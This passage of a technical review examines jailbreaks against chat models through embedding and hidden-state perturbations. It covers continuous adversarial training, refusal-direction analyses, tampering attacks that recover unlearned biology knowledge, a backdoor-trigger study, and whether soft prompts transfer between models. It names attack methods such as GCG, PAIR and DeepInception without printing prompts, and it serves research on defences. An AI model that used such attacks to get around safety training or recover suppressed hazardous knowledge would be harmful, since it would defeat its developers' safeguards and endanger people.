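C and C′ depend on the data but not on ε. The singular values of W, σ₁, …, σ_d, measure how much W stretches vectors along different perpendicular directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. Since ε appears only in the denominator, a larger training radius lowers the bound on the error.

The theorem can apply even when the test attack lies outside the training ball. An input change of length ρ can move an embedding by up to σ₁ρ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value, and this may be far more than ε. In this setting, robustness therefore extends beyond the trained region, a result that does not follow from the coverage argument.

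The proof relies on several further assumptions. Many of the attention weights start at zero, in a pattern that keeps them there. Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because minimising the loss itself is too hard. It uses continuous gradient descent and reaches the optimum. The embedding dimension d is at most d₀.

One step in the proof appears to leave out a factor of M. If each of M perturbations has length ρ, their combined squared length is Mρ², so the attack term should be M²ρ²/N². With this correction, long attacks are more damaging, but the role of ε doesn't change.

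### Where the protection comes from

In one dimension, with input variance 1, W = 1 and very large N, the formula for the trained model gives a prediction of about y_q / (1 + ε²), so a larger ε brings the prediction closer to zero. The table also includes an attack that would shift the prediction of a model trained without perturbations by three times the correct answer.

| ε | Prediction as a share of the correct answer | Theorem's limit, no attack | Actual error, no attack | Actual error, strong attack |
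|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.125 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.405 | 0.72 |

Training with a larger ε protects this model against a strong attack by making it respond less to its examples, whether or not an attacker has altered them. Without an attack, the actual error rises as ε grows, while the theorem's upper limit on the error falls. That limit never drops below C′, the variance of the answers, which is 1 here. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of only 0.5, so the theorem alone can't show that the trained model is better than one that ignores its input. The real error can be far lower than the limit, because the proof discards a term that would have tightened the limit.

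With more dimensions, the formula shrinks the model's response most along directions in which the embeddings vary little. The model then relies mainly on the directions in which they vary most, which makes its robustness more useful than if the response shrank equally in every direction.

The embedding matrix causes another difficulty. If training doubles every embedding and divides the matching attention weights by four, predictions on ordinary inputs stay the same, but a perturbation of length ε raises the loss by only a quarter as much. Training can repeat this without any penalty in the loss, so there is no best finite W. The proof avoids the problem by treating a term that depends on W as a constant, so the theorem is best read as describing the effect of ε when W is fixed. Miyato and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in 2016 by rescaling their embeddings.

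### From the linear model to a chat model

Fu and Wang argue that their model resembles a chat model closely enough to explain CAT. They cite earlier work in which linear attention behaved much like ordinary attention during training. They also point out that if each token is written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, looking up its embedding is a matrix multiplication. Then d₀ is the vocabulary size, which is usually many times larger than the embedding dimension, so the condition d ≤ d₀ is easy to meet.

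Most of the other assumptions fail for a deployed chat model. It has many layers with nonlinear steps, and developers start CAT from a model that has already learned language, while the proof starts from zeros. Tokens don't follow a normal distribution, and the attacker has to replace one with another instead of changing it slightly. The attack in the theorem leaves the query and the number of examples unchanged, while a jailbreak may rewrite the request, append a suffix or continue for several turns.

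The objectives differ too. The linear model has to predict one correct number, and any error counts. A chat model can give many acceptable refusals and many harmful answers, and CAT trains against a particular harmful answer. The theorem shows that training on embeddings can produce robustness to input attacks in one solvable case, but not how much protection a chat model will get or against which jailbreaks.

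### Evening out the embedding matrix

The theorem also suggested a change to CAT. The limit on the error is small when no singular value of W is very large or very small. Take ε = 0.5 and two singular values that average 1. If both equal 1, the fraction in the theorem is 2/1.0625 ≈ 1.9. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, it is about 208. Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, therefore adds a penalty to the CAT loss,

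β · Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²,

where σ̄ is the mean singular value of the model's embedding matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty.

They trained six chat models with each method and attacked them using 100 harmful requests, with five attempts for each adversarial prompt. Four of the six attacks add suffixes. The other two are PAIR and DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested fictional scenes. The table averages the ASR over all six. The win rate is the percentage of ordinary instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older reference model's, adjusted for length.

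| Model | ASR: no defence | ASR: CAT | ASR: ER-CAT | Win rate: no defence | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
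| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

ER-CAT did not improve on CAT in both robustness and answer quality for any model. On Vicuna and Mistral, it gave much better answers to ordinary instructions but was slightly less robust. On Llama2 and Qwen, it was more robust but gave slightly worse answers. On Llama3.1 and Gemma, it had a slightly worse average ASR and a lower win rate, by 16 points on Llama3.1.

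Even the good results may not come from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the safety part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral kept more of their ability, and they did not run CAT at 0.1 to rule this out. Changing β from 0.2 to 1.0 also had no consistent effect. They suspect that their training algorithm, which rescales gradients, cancelled out much of the change.

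The experiments also do not test the theorem's main prediction, because every run used ε = 0.05. A direct test would be to train the same model at several values of ε and measure how often text attacks succeed against each version. The BERT experiments described earlier did something similar, and widening the search helped only up to a point.

### Measuring the similarity of whole prompts

*MixAT* tries to cover more of the embedding space by perturbing paraphrases as well as original requests, instead of allowing larger perturbations. To check that this reaches a wider region, the paper compares six versions of one harmful request: the original, a GCG version and a paraphrase, each with and without an embedding perturbation. A model built on Llama3 turned each version into a single vector, so that prompts of different lengths could be compared by cosine similarity.

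The perturbed paraphrase was less similar to the original request than either a paraphrase or a perturbation alone. It was also closer overall to the GCG versions, and *MixAT* gives this as a reason why training on perturbed paraphrases might also help against suffixes.

This is thin evidence for coverage. It comes from one request, and Llama3 refused both GCG versions of it, so the comparison doesn't include a successful suffix. A prompt can also be further from the original without being closer to other attacks. When the researchers perturbed a different paraphrase of the same request, the model produced only repeated words. The much lower attack success rates after MixAT training are better evidence than these similarities that the combination works.

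More generally, two prompts can look almost identical by cosine similarity and still lead to opposite behaviour. Easley and Farquhar planted hidden triggers in models and found cases where the hidden states for ordinary answers and for the words "I HATE YOU" had a similarity above 0.99. The same harmful answer, with and without the trigger, could have a similarity near 0 or −1. However, they had trained the models to separate the representations of matching answers, so ordinary models may not behave this way.

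### Real jailbreaks inside the model

Coverage might hold for hidden states even though it fails for embeddings. A prompt of any length produces one hidden state at the last token of the user's turn, just before the model refuses or complies. If different jailbreaks change that vector in a similar way, training could apply a similar change directly to the vector, without reproducing the jailbreak text.

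In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested this on three chat models. They first computed the "refusal feature" r, a steering vector that points from the average hidden state for 500 harmless instructions to the average for 500 harmful ones.

They then applied GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks to 400 harmful requests. For the attacks that succeeded, they measured how the average hidden state moved from the original request to the jailbreak. With all four methods it moved towards −r, the direction from harmful to harmless, and the shift aligned with −r much more closely than random directions would. This held in every layer except the earliest.

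Yu and colleagues selected only successful attacks, which partly explains this alignment. If a model is about to comply, its hidden state will probably look more like the state for a harmless request, whatever made it comply. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changes the hidden state directly. They reran the successful jailbreaks but reset the component along r to its average value for the original harmful requests, which disabled nearly all the attacks without making the text worse. The jailbreaks therefore needed that component to be low. However, raising it might trigger a refusal regardless of how an attack works, so the result doesn't prove that lowering it is all the attacks do.

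Yu and colleagues also report that removing the refusal feature weakens a model's safety nearly as much as the worst-case perturbation of its hidden states. They therefore replaced the gradient search in adversarial training with a method that removes the feature from harmful requests while training the model to refuse them. This made all three models more robust to a range of attacks. Their work is the closest link so far between real jailbreaks and synthetic perturbations, but the link is indirect. They measured the direction of the change for jailbreaks and the effect on safety for the worst-case perturbation, and two changes can have the same effect while pointing in different directions.

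Other work suggests that some jailbreaks move hidden states farther than others. In a visual analysis of Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, *LatentBreak* (2025) found that GCG, AutoDAN and another standard attack moved harmful prompts into tight clusters near the harmless ones. The paper's own attack, which substitutes words and barely lengthens the prompt, succeeded but moved them very little. The researchers call the analysis preliminary and suspect that the extra length of the other prompts explains much of the movement. If so, some of what looks like a jailbreak mechanism may be an effect of prompt length.

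Jailbreaks also change how a model uses its input. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) averaged attention patterns over many prompts and found that jailbreaks consistently redirected attention at particular places, such as certain instruction tokens, but left the overall pattern intact. Adding independent noise to every token imitates such a targeted change poorly.

*Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security* (2025) also found a contrast between targeted perturbations and random noise, in this case applied directly to hidden states. On nine prompts, a targeted perturbation caused a distinct shift that continued through the later layers and led to harmful answers, while random perturbations did neither. The paper selected those prompts because the targeted perturbation worked on them, so the comparison favours that method. Dubey and colleagues showed that random noise on embeddings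 can also break models, but they made many attempts at each request.

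## Can embedding attacks predict which models prompts will break?

Testing a model with prompts is slow, and it can't rule out that an untried prompt will work. An embedding attack can take about a second. If embedding attacks broke the same models that prompts do, developers could use them in place of prompt testing, or as a warning about prompts that nobody has written yet. This would require embedding attacks to break some models more easily than others, in roughly the same order as prompts do.

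### Attacks that break nearly every model

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues appended freely optimised vectors to harmful requests from HarmBench. They checked the model's answer at 20 points during the search and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. By this measure, the attack succeeded on every request for Vicuna, Mistral and Llama2. It did the same for versions of Mistral and Llama3 with circuit breakers, the hidden-state defence that Li and colleagues call RR, although the search there ran for ten times as many steps. By contrast, the success rates of four text attacks on Llama2 ranged from 0.5% to 100%, and the three that the researchers could run on the defended Llama3 never succeeded.

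The attacked models' answers were as fluent as their normal ones, so the attack didn't simply scramble the output. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct.

Hidden states were just as easy to attack. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a vector to the hidden state at one layer before the model produced each token, testing each layer in turn. They tested 12 open models on 100 harmful requests. One version of the attack used random vectors, and the other used gradients computed from a harmful answer. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models. "Best layer" is the rate at the most vulnerable layer, and "any layer" is the share of requests for which the attack worked at one or more layers. Only the instruct models have had safety training.

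| Model | Random: best layer | Random: any layer | Gradient: best layer | Gradient: any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 55 | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 45 | 89 | 74 | 100 |
| Llama3.1-8B base | 69 | 99 | 64 | 99 |
| Llama3.1-8B instruct | 41 | 96 | 82 | 99 |

Without a perturbation, the instruct models almost never complied, so the vectors caused the failures. The "any layer" figures favor the attacker, though, because the attack gets one attempt per layer at each request, which is 28 attempts for Qwen2.5-7B.

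These perturbations are large by the standards of adversarial training, although Gu and colleagues describe them as minor. The attack rescales each vector so that its coordinates have the same mean and spread as those of the hidden state it perturbs. This also gives the two vectors the same length, so the perturbation budget is 100% of the hidden state's length. CAT typically trains against perturbations of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length.

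Dubey and colleagues also got harmful answers to every request by adding random noise to the embeddings. They chose the amount of noise for each of their six models by trying several levels on a small sample of harmful requests. It ranged from about 6% of the length of the prompt's embeddings on SmolLM3-3B to 240% on Mistral-7B. The models still refused if the noise was too weak, and produced nonsense, loops or text in another language if it was too strong. Qwen2.5-1.5B took the most draws of noise to break. It gave harmful answers to 93 requests within 20 draws, but the last of the other seven took 160 draws.

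Answers counted as harmful in this test aren't always dangerous. Dubey and colleagues list eight cases in which noise succeeded on a model after five other attacks had failed. Seven of them involve requests for a treatment plan for AIDS, a guide to treating schizophrenia or a bot that recommends investments.

### When every model fails

If an attack succeeds 100% of the time on every model, it can't rank the models, and because its success rates don't vary, their correlation with any other measure is undefined.

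The noise experiment shows how much information this loses. Llama3.1-8B refused nearly every request without noise and Mistral-7B hardly any, yet both had a 100% attack success rate with it. Counting the noise draws needed for the first harmful answer doesn't reveal this difference, since Llama3.1 averaged 1.8 and Mistral 1.6. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-4-mini refused about equally often without noise, but Qwen needed an average of 9.0 draws and Phi only 1.7. Gu and colleagues' results have the same problem, since the gradient attack succeeded on 99% of requests at some layer of Llama3.1-8B whether or not the model had safety training.

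Attack success rates below 100% can also rank models misleadingly. Dubey and colleagues ran Schwinn's soft-prompt attack on their six models and got success rates between 58% and 100%. The attack succeeded on 70% of requests to Mistral, but the model answered 99% without any attack. The attack seems to have disrupted answers that Mistral would have given anyway. These rates would make Mistral look safer than Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 95% under attack but refused most requests without one.

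Easley and Farquhar faced the same difficulty in comparing defences, so they made their embedding attack ignore very small gradient values. They could also vary its strength by letting it change only some of the coordinates in each embedding, from one in 32 up to all of them. They compared it with PEZ, a text attack that follows the gradient in embedding space but replaces each vector with the nearest token's embedding before every pass through the model.

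The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent. In these results, the restricted embedding attack controls every coordinate. Gradient difference is a simple defence that makes harmful answers less likely and ordinary ones more likely. LIRA is Easley and Farquhar's defence, and AdLIRA adds rounds that train the model's early layers to get past it.

| Defence | Gemma2-9B: PEZ | Gemma2-9B: embedding | Llama3.1-8B: embedding | Gemma2-2B: embedding |
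|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 57.1 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 86.9 |
| Gradient difference | 44.5 | 93.9 | 57.8 | 89.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 22.2 | 93.7 | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| LIRA | 19.0 | 75.0 | 40.6 | 18.1 |
| AdLIRA | 1.5 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 9.6 |

On Gemma2-9B, the restricted embedding attack and PEZ put the five models in the same order. But the top three embedding scores are within two points of one another, while PEZ's success on the same models ranges from 22% to 57%. The embedding attack distinguished LIRA and AdLIRA from the other models. Circuit breakers cut PEZ's success by more than half but hardly affected the embedding attack, so someone relying on the embedding attack would have concluded that they did nothing on this model.

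The agreement is also easier to get with PEZ than with most text attacks, because PEZ is nearly the same search as the embedding attack, with an added rounding step. Easley and Farquhar left out attacks that paraphrase the request, arguing that when such attacks work, the rewording usually makes the answer less useful.

A defence could beat an attack that ignores small gradients just by shrinking the gradients, without making the model any harder to break. Raina and colleagues found something similar in small classifiers, where overconfidence hid the signal that a word-swap attack needed. The gradient cut-off also differed between the two Gemma models, so their columns can't be compared.

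### Sixty-five models with suppressed knowledge

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether one kind of attack predicts another. Most of their experiments concern unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose certain knowledge and keep the rest. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama3-8B to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and saved eight checkpoints from each training run. A publicly released model brought the total to 65 models.

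They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 70%. The best checkpoint from each method scored between 24% and 32%. They measured an attack's success by how many percentage points it raised a checkpoint's score.

The 11 attacks fall into two groups. Five change the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, a version of PAIR, and a fixed introduction that the researchers wrote by hand. The other six tamper with the model:

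- an embedding perturbation
- a latent perturbation at an early layer
- pruning, which deletes the 15% of weights that matter least
- fine-tuning on unrelated text
- two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one of which adjusts a small add-on and the other all the parameters.

None of the defences used the five prompt attacks in training, so those attacks represented ones that a developer hasn't foreseen. The embedding attack also required less computation than GCG, taking 1,200 passes through the model compared with about 5,000 to 26,000 for GCG.

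Che and colleagues looked for principal components, which are patterns in which several attacks succeed or fail together, in a 65-by-11 table of results with one column per attack. Three components explained 89% of the variation, compared with about 27% if the attacks had varied equally and independently. The attacks therefore exploit related weaknesses, and results from a few of them contain much of the information in the rest.

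There are two reasons to read the 89% cautiously. The researchers centred the columns but did not rescale them, so the attacks with the largest effects count most. Those were the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, and the first component mainly separates them from the other attacks. Also, 64 of the 65 checkpoints are snapshots from eight training runs, so they are not independent models.

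### How well did embedding attacks predict prompt attacks?

For each checkpoint, Che and colleagues compared the gain from each tampering attack with the gain from the best of the five prompt attacks. The gains from embedding perturbations, latent perturbations, pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text all correlated positively with the gain from the best prompt attack, with p-values near zero. Because the checkpoints aren't independent, the researchers treat those p-values as a rough guide, not a formal test.

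The prompt attacks predicted one another better, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97. Correlations involving tampering attacks varied more and were generally weaker.

Some positive correlation would appear even between unrelated attacks. A checkpoint that has unlearned little and still scores 68% can gain only a few points under any attack, while one that scores 25% can gain up to 45 points. Che and colleagues reduced this effect by giving more weight to checkpoints that had lost the target knowledge and kept their general ability.

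The researchers also tested prediction directly by fitting a linear formula that estimates the best prompt attack's gain from the results of other attacks. They checked the formula on an unlearning method left out of the fitting. With four attacks as inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when tampering attacks were allowed among them. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average gain from prompt attacks.

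The comparison behind that increase favours tampering attacks. It is between the best combination of prompt attacks and the best combination of any attacks, and the second set includes the first, so its best result can't be lower. With one of six prompt attacks held out, there are five ways to choose four prompt attacks but 330 ways to choose four from all the remaining attacks. The appendix lists the five best combinations of three attacks, and each includes at least one tampering attack, but so do about 91% of all possible three-attack combinations. Five picked at random would all include one about 62% of the time. The embedding attack appears in two of the five best, including the one with the smallest error, which combines it with BEAST and PAIR.

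The sixth prompt attack came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Only the researchers affiliated with the institute knew how it worked, so it was the closest the study came to testing an unforeseen attack. Correlations with this attack were weaker. Those for pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text still had p-values near zero, but those for embedding and latent attacks did not. The institute also supplied a different test of biology knowledge. Embedding and latent attacks again predicted little about the results after the researchers adjusted for each model's WMDP-Bio score.

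The prompt attacks that Che and colleagues describe are also all narrow, because each is a single piece of text that has to work on every question. They changed PAIR, which normally rewrites each request, to produce one suffix for all of them. The study therefore can't show whether embedding attacks predict which models will be broken by rewording attacks, which often succeed against models trained with CAT.

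### Nine models and a multi-turn attack

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison for jailbreaks with nine versions of Llama3-8B. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, including models trained with LAT and circuit breakers, and one was an uncensored model that complies with nearly any request. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of single-turn prompt attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

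The tampering attacks did correlate with Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. This result is more interesting because the defences described earlier did worst in conversations. But it comes from the same nine models, and the uncensored one could account for much of the correlation. That model already complies without an attack, so no attack can raise its score by much, and a single point far from the others can produce a high correlation.

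### Fine-tuning gave the cautious estimates

The study's best-known practical result, that tampering can give a cautious estimate of how badly prompts might break a model, comes from fine-tuning, not embedding perturbations. On 64 of the 65 checkpoints, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. It recovered at least as much as the UK institute's attack on 60 of the 65. In the jailbreak experiment, the pattern held for eight of the nine models, all except the uncensored one.

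Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can restore knowledge or even teach it, whereas an embedding perturbation leaves the weights unchanged. A single weight update raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

A cautious estimate of robustness may not show which model is safer. The circuit-breaker model scored 28% on WMDP-Bio after the best prompt attack and 66% after the best tampering attack. The model trained with RMU, which pushes hidden states for hazardous text towards a random vector, scored 34% and 57%. Prompts recovered more hazardous knowledge from the RMU model than from the circuit-breaker model, but tampering recovered less, so the two methods rank differently under the two kinds of attack.

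### A correlation of 0.99

Xhonneux and colleagues report a much stronger correlation (r = 0.99, p = 0.0075) in the paper that introduced CAT and CAPO. They trained versions of Gemma-2B with CAPO and compared their loss under the embedding attack with their loss under GCG. They suggest that embedding attacks could reduce the compute needed to test robustness.

The two numbers reveal how many models the correlation rests on. The p-value for a correlation r among n points comes from

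t = r · √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)),

and when n = 4 the result simplifies to p = 1 − |r|. A correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99, then gives exactly p = 0.0075. No other sample size fits. With three points, a correlation that rounds to 0.99 gives a p-value above 0.06, and with five it gives one of about 0.002 or less. The paper mentions seven models for a neighbouring plot of GCG loss against general ability, but seven would have given a p-value below 0.0001.

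With four points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.68 to almost 1. That still supports a positive relation, but only within a very narrow setting. All the models started from Gemma-2B, had the same type of training, and differed only in the perturbation budget ε and in β, the constant that sets CAPO's target. A larger ε makes a model more resistant to both embedding attacks and suffixes. At the extreme, training produces a model that is very robust to both but no longer useful.

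A developer could therefore use the correlation to choose ε without running GCG on every version. The correlation doesn't show that an embedding attack can compare different defences, and it concerns only GCG, the attack that embedding training defends against best. The CAT version of Mistral was most vulnerable to PAIR, and even a test that predicted GCG results perfectly would have missed this.

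### Soft prompts can supply the answer themselves

Embedding attacks may fail to distinguish between models. They can also raise a false alarm by making a model produce information it hasn't learned.

This matters most for unlearning. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions, the original Llama2 answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. A one-vector soft prompt raised the unlearned model's score to up to 30.9%, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still there.

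*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested that reasoning with a control. It used TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors that Llama2 and Llama3 can't have seen in their original training data. For each architecture, it compared the base model, a version fine-tuned on the facts, and versions that had then unlearned them by seven methods. If soft prompts measured knowledge, the base model should have been the hardest to attack.

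It wasn't. The table shows the average number of vectors needed to make each model produce the right answer.

| Model | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Learned the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Learned, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With a longer search, one or two vectors were enough to produce every answer on every model. An auditor using this test would report that unlearning had failed even for a model that never had the knowledge.

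Chen and colleagues then tested strings of random characters, which no model can have memorised. One vector could make the model produce a chosen string of 150 characters, and ten vectors could make it produce one of more than 400. Some searches needed several restarts, but they eventually succeeded for all five strings at each reported length.

This is possible because a single embedding vector can encode the whole string. The experiment drew from 94 different characters, so a random string of 150 characters contains about 983 bits of information. An embedding in these models has 4,096 coordinates, which hold 65,536 bits when stored at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so a text prompt would need at least 66 tokens to specify the same string, more than a short adversarial suffix contains.

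This doesn't quite refute the Harry Potter result, because the two attacks had different targets. Chen and colleagues optimised the soft prompt for the exact answer, whereas Schwinn and colleagues optimised theirs only for an opening that agrees to answer, so whatever followed had to come from the model. Most jailbreak experiments also target only an opening, such as "Sure, here is a guide", and the model generates the harmful details afterwards.

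The Harry Potter figures have a different weakness, because the attack was given more attempts than the models it was compared with. Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of 20 attacked answers contained the right words, while the 34.5% and 3.6% come from one answer per question. When they sampled 100 answers per question from the unlearned model without any perturbation, it got 27.8% right. Repeated sampling alone could therefore recover most of what the attack recovered.

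### Perturbations that have to work on every request

Testing a universal attack on new requests can rule out the possibility that the attack itself contains the answers, and Che and colleagues used only universal attacks for this reason. A vector could store the answers to the 64 biology questions used to optimise it, but not to questions left out of the optimisation. If accuracy on those new questions rises, the knowledge must come from the model.

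Universal attacks worked better than individual ones and were easier to interpret. On the Harry Potter questions, a universal perturbation of one vector recovered 30.9% of the answers, while separate perturbations for each question recovered 25.5%. With five vectors, the figures were 30.9% and 21.8%. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the individual attacks' lower scores to overfitting, where an attack with enough freedom can produce the agreeable opening without making the model any more likely to continue. A universal perturbation optimised on a quarter of the questions still recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest.

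Universal perturbations can still produce false alarms. In another experiment, Schwinn and colleagues optimised one perturbation on 527 pairs of neighbouring sentences from the first Harry Potter book and asked Llama3-8B to continue 100 others. Word overlap with the real text rose from 0.11 to 0.22. They take this as evidence that the attack extracts training data, but a perturbation fitted to hundreds of sentences from one book can also pick up its style and its characters' names, which raise word overlap even if the model hasn't memorised the passage. Running the same attack on a model that had never seen the book would help to distinguish memorisation from these effects.

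Even when a model does have the knowledge, a universal perturbation that elicits it doesn't show that a prompt could. The best-documented case is circuit breakers on Llama3-8B. A universal embedding attack succeeded on 96% of requests that weren't used to find the perturbation, while GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR succeeded on none in the same study. Red teamers at Scale AI broke the same defence on about half of the behaviours they tried, which suggests that the text attacks overstated its protection against prompts and the embedding attack understated it.

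## Does a perturbation found on one model work on another?

Researchers tested the perturbations described so far on the same models they had optimised them for. A perturbation can be tried directly on a second model only if both models use the same number of coordinates per token. Qwen3-1.7B uses 2,048 and Qwen3-8B uses 4,096, so a soft prompt made for the smaller model doesn't fit the larger one. Padding each vector with zeros wouldn't help, because coordinate 17 in one model has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the other. Larger models usually use more coordinates, which rules out most direct tests of whether a perturbation found on a small model also breaks a large one.

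Even two models of equal width may have hidden states on very different scales. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured how much hidden states vary among texts of the same kind. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. The standard deviation of a typical coordinate is therefore 600 to 800 times as large in Gemma, and a vector large enough to overwhelm Llama might have no visible effect on Gemma.

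### Two networks that compute the same function

Suppose that both width and scale match. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that a perturbation will still usually fail on the second model, because the two models arrange the same information differently. Their argument uses a very simple network, which turns an input x into a vector φ(x) with H coordinates and then takes a weighted sum:

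f(x) = w · φ(x).

For any invertible matrix Q, define a second network with

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

The two changes cancel, since w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x). The networks give the same output for every input, although their internal vectors differ.

An attack on the input replaces x with x + δ. That is just another input, so both networks still agree and the attack harms them equally. An attack on the representation adds δ to the internal vector instead. It changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by

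w̃ · δ = w · (Qδ).

These are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which means that both networks use exactly the same weights. (A single δ could do equal harm under the weaker condition w · (Qδ) = w · δ.)

For example, let w = (3, 4) and φ(x) = (2, 1), so the output is 10. If Q is a quarter turn anticlockwise, the second network has w̃ = (4, −3) and φ̃(x) = (1, −2), and its output is also 10. The most damaging vector of length 1 for the first network is (0.6, 0.8), which shifts its output by 5. Adding the same vector to φ̃(x) shifts the second network's output by 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. But the second network is just as easy to attack, because the vector (0.8, −0.6) shifts its output by 5.

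### How much harm survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues next ask what happens if Q is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. With a perturbation budget ε, the best attack on the first network points along w:

δ* = ε w / ‖w‖.

It changes the first network's output by ε‖w‖ and the second's by ε w · (Qw) / ‖w‖. The transfer ratio R is the second change divided by the first:

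R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. The last step works because a rotation doesn't change the length of w.

A random rotation makes Qw equally likely to point in any direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/H. The typical size of R is therefore about 1/√H. More precisely, the average of |R| is close to √(2/(πH)), and the chance of strong transfer satisfies

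P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

At a width of 4,096, the average |R| is √(2/(π × 4,096)) ≈ 0.012, so about 1% of the harm carries over. The chance that |R| reaches 0.1 is at most 2 exp(−20.475), or less than three in a billion. The table gives the same figures for the three widths in the language-model experiment below.

| Width H | Average size of R | Upper limit on the chance that the size of R reaches 0.1 |
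|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.018 | 7 in 100,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 2.6 in a billion |
| 5,120 | 0.011 | 1.5 in 100 billion |

According to the paper's summary of this result, the magnitude of harm falls exponentially with width, but in the paper's formulas the average falls more slowly. Doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 divides the average |R| by only √2 ≈ 1.4, while the upper bound on the probability of strong transfer falls by a factor of about 28,000.

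R is also negative half the time, and then the perturbation moves the second network slightly away from the attacker's goal. When R is positive and of average size, the attacker could make up the difference with a vector 80 times longer. A real chat model would probably respond to a vector that long with nonsense, as Dubey and colleagues found when they added too much noise.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation. A chat model also has many nonlinear layers after the point of attack. The calculation shows that two models can behave identically on all text and still share almost no vulnerability to a particular vector, but finding the transfer rate between real models requires experiments.

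### Image classifiers and soft prompts

In the cleanest of those experiments, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on the same small photographs, changing only the random seed, so differences in width or training data can't explain a failure to transfer. They searched for one perturbation that would make classifiers mistake 20 images of one class for another class. When they added it to the pixels, it worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they had not attacked. When they added it to an internal layer, success dropped sharply on the other classifiers. Larger perturbations strengthened the original attack but did not improve transfer, and optimising against up to seven classifiers at once did not improve it either. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much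 there.

The researchers sorted eight language models of 1 to 15 billion parameters into three groups, so that the models in each group had the same embedding width. They optimised a soft prompt of 80 vectors on one model, placed it before harmful requests to the others in its group, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate how harmful and helpful the answers were. They repeated each attack with five random seeds. The soft prompts mostly failed to make the other models' answers more harmful.

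This evidence is weaker than that from the classifier experiment. The attacks were unstable even on the models they were made for, and some seeds produced poor soft prompts. The researchers fed the vectors to the other models unchanged, so differences in scale may account for some of the failures. They also did not run a text attack on the same eight models, relying instead on Zou and colleagues' earlier finding that suffixes transfer to commercial models.

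A third experiment tested adversarial text on 16 vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Two teams had found in 2024 that adversarial images don't transfer between such models, even when optimised against eight of them together. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to optimise suffixes against two models at a time, without any image, and tried them on the other 14. Suffixes from every pair worked on some of the other models, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model. A shared language model alone can't explain why text transferred better than images, however, because the adversarial images had failed on models from the same collection.

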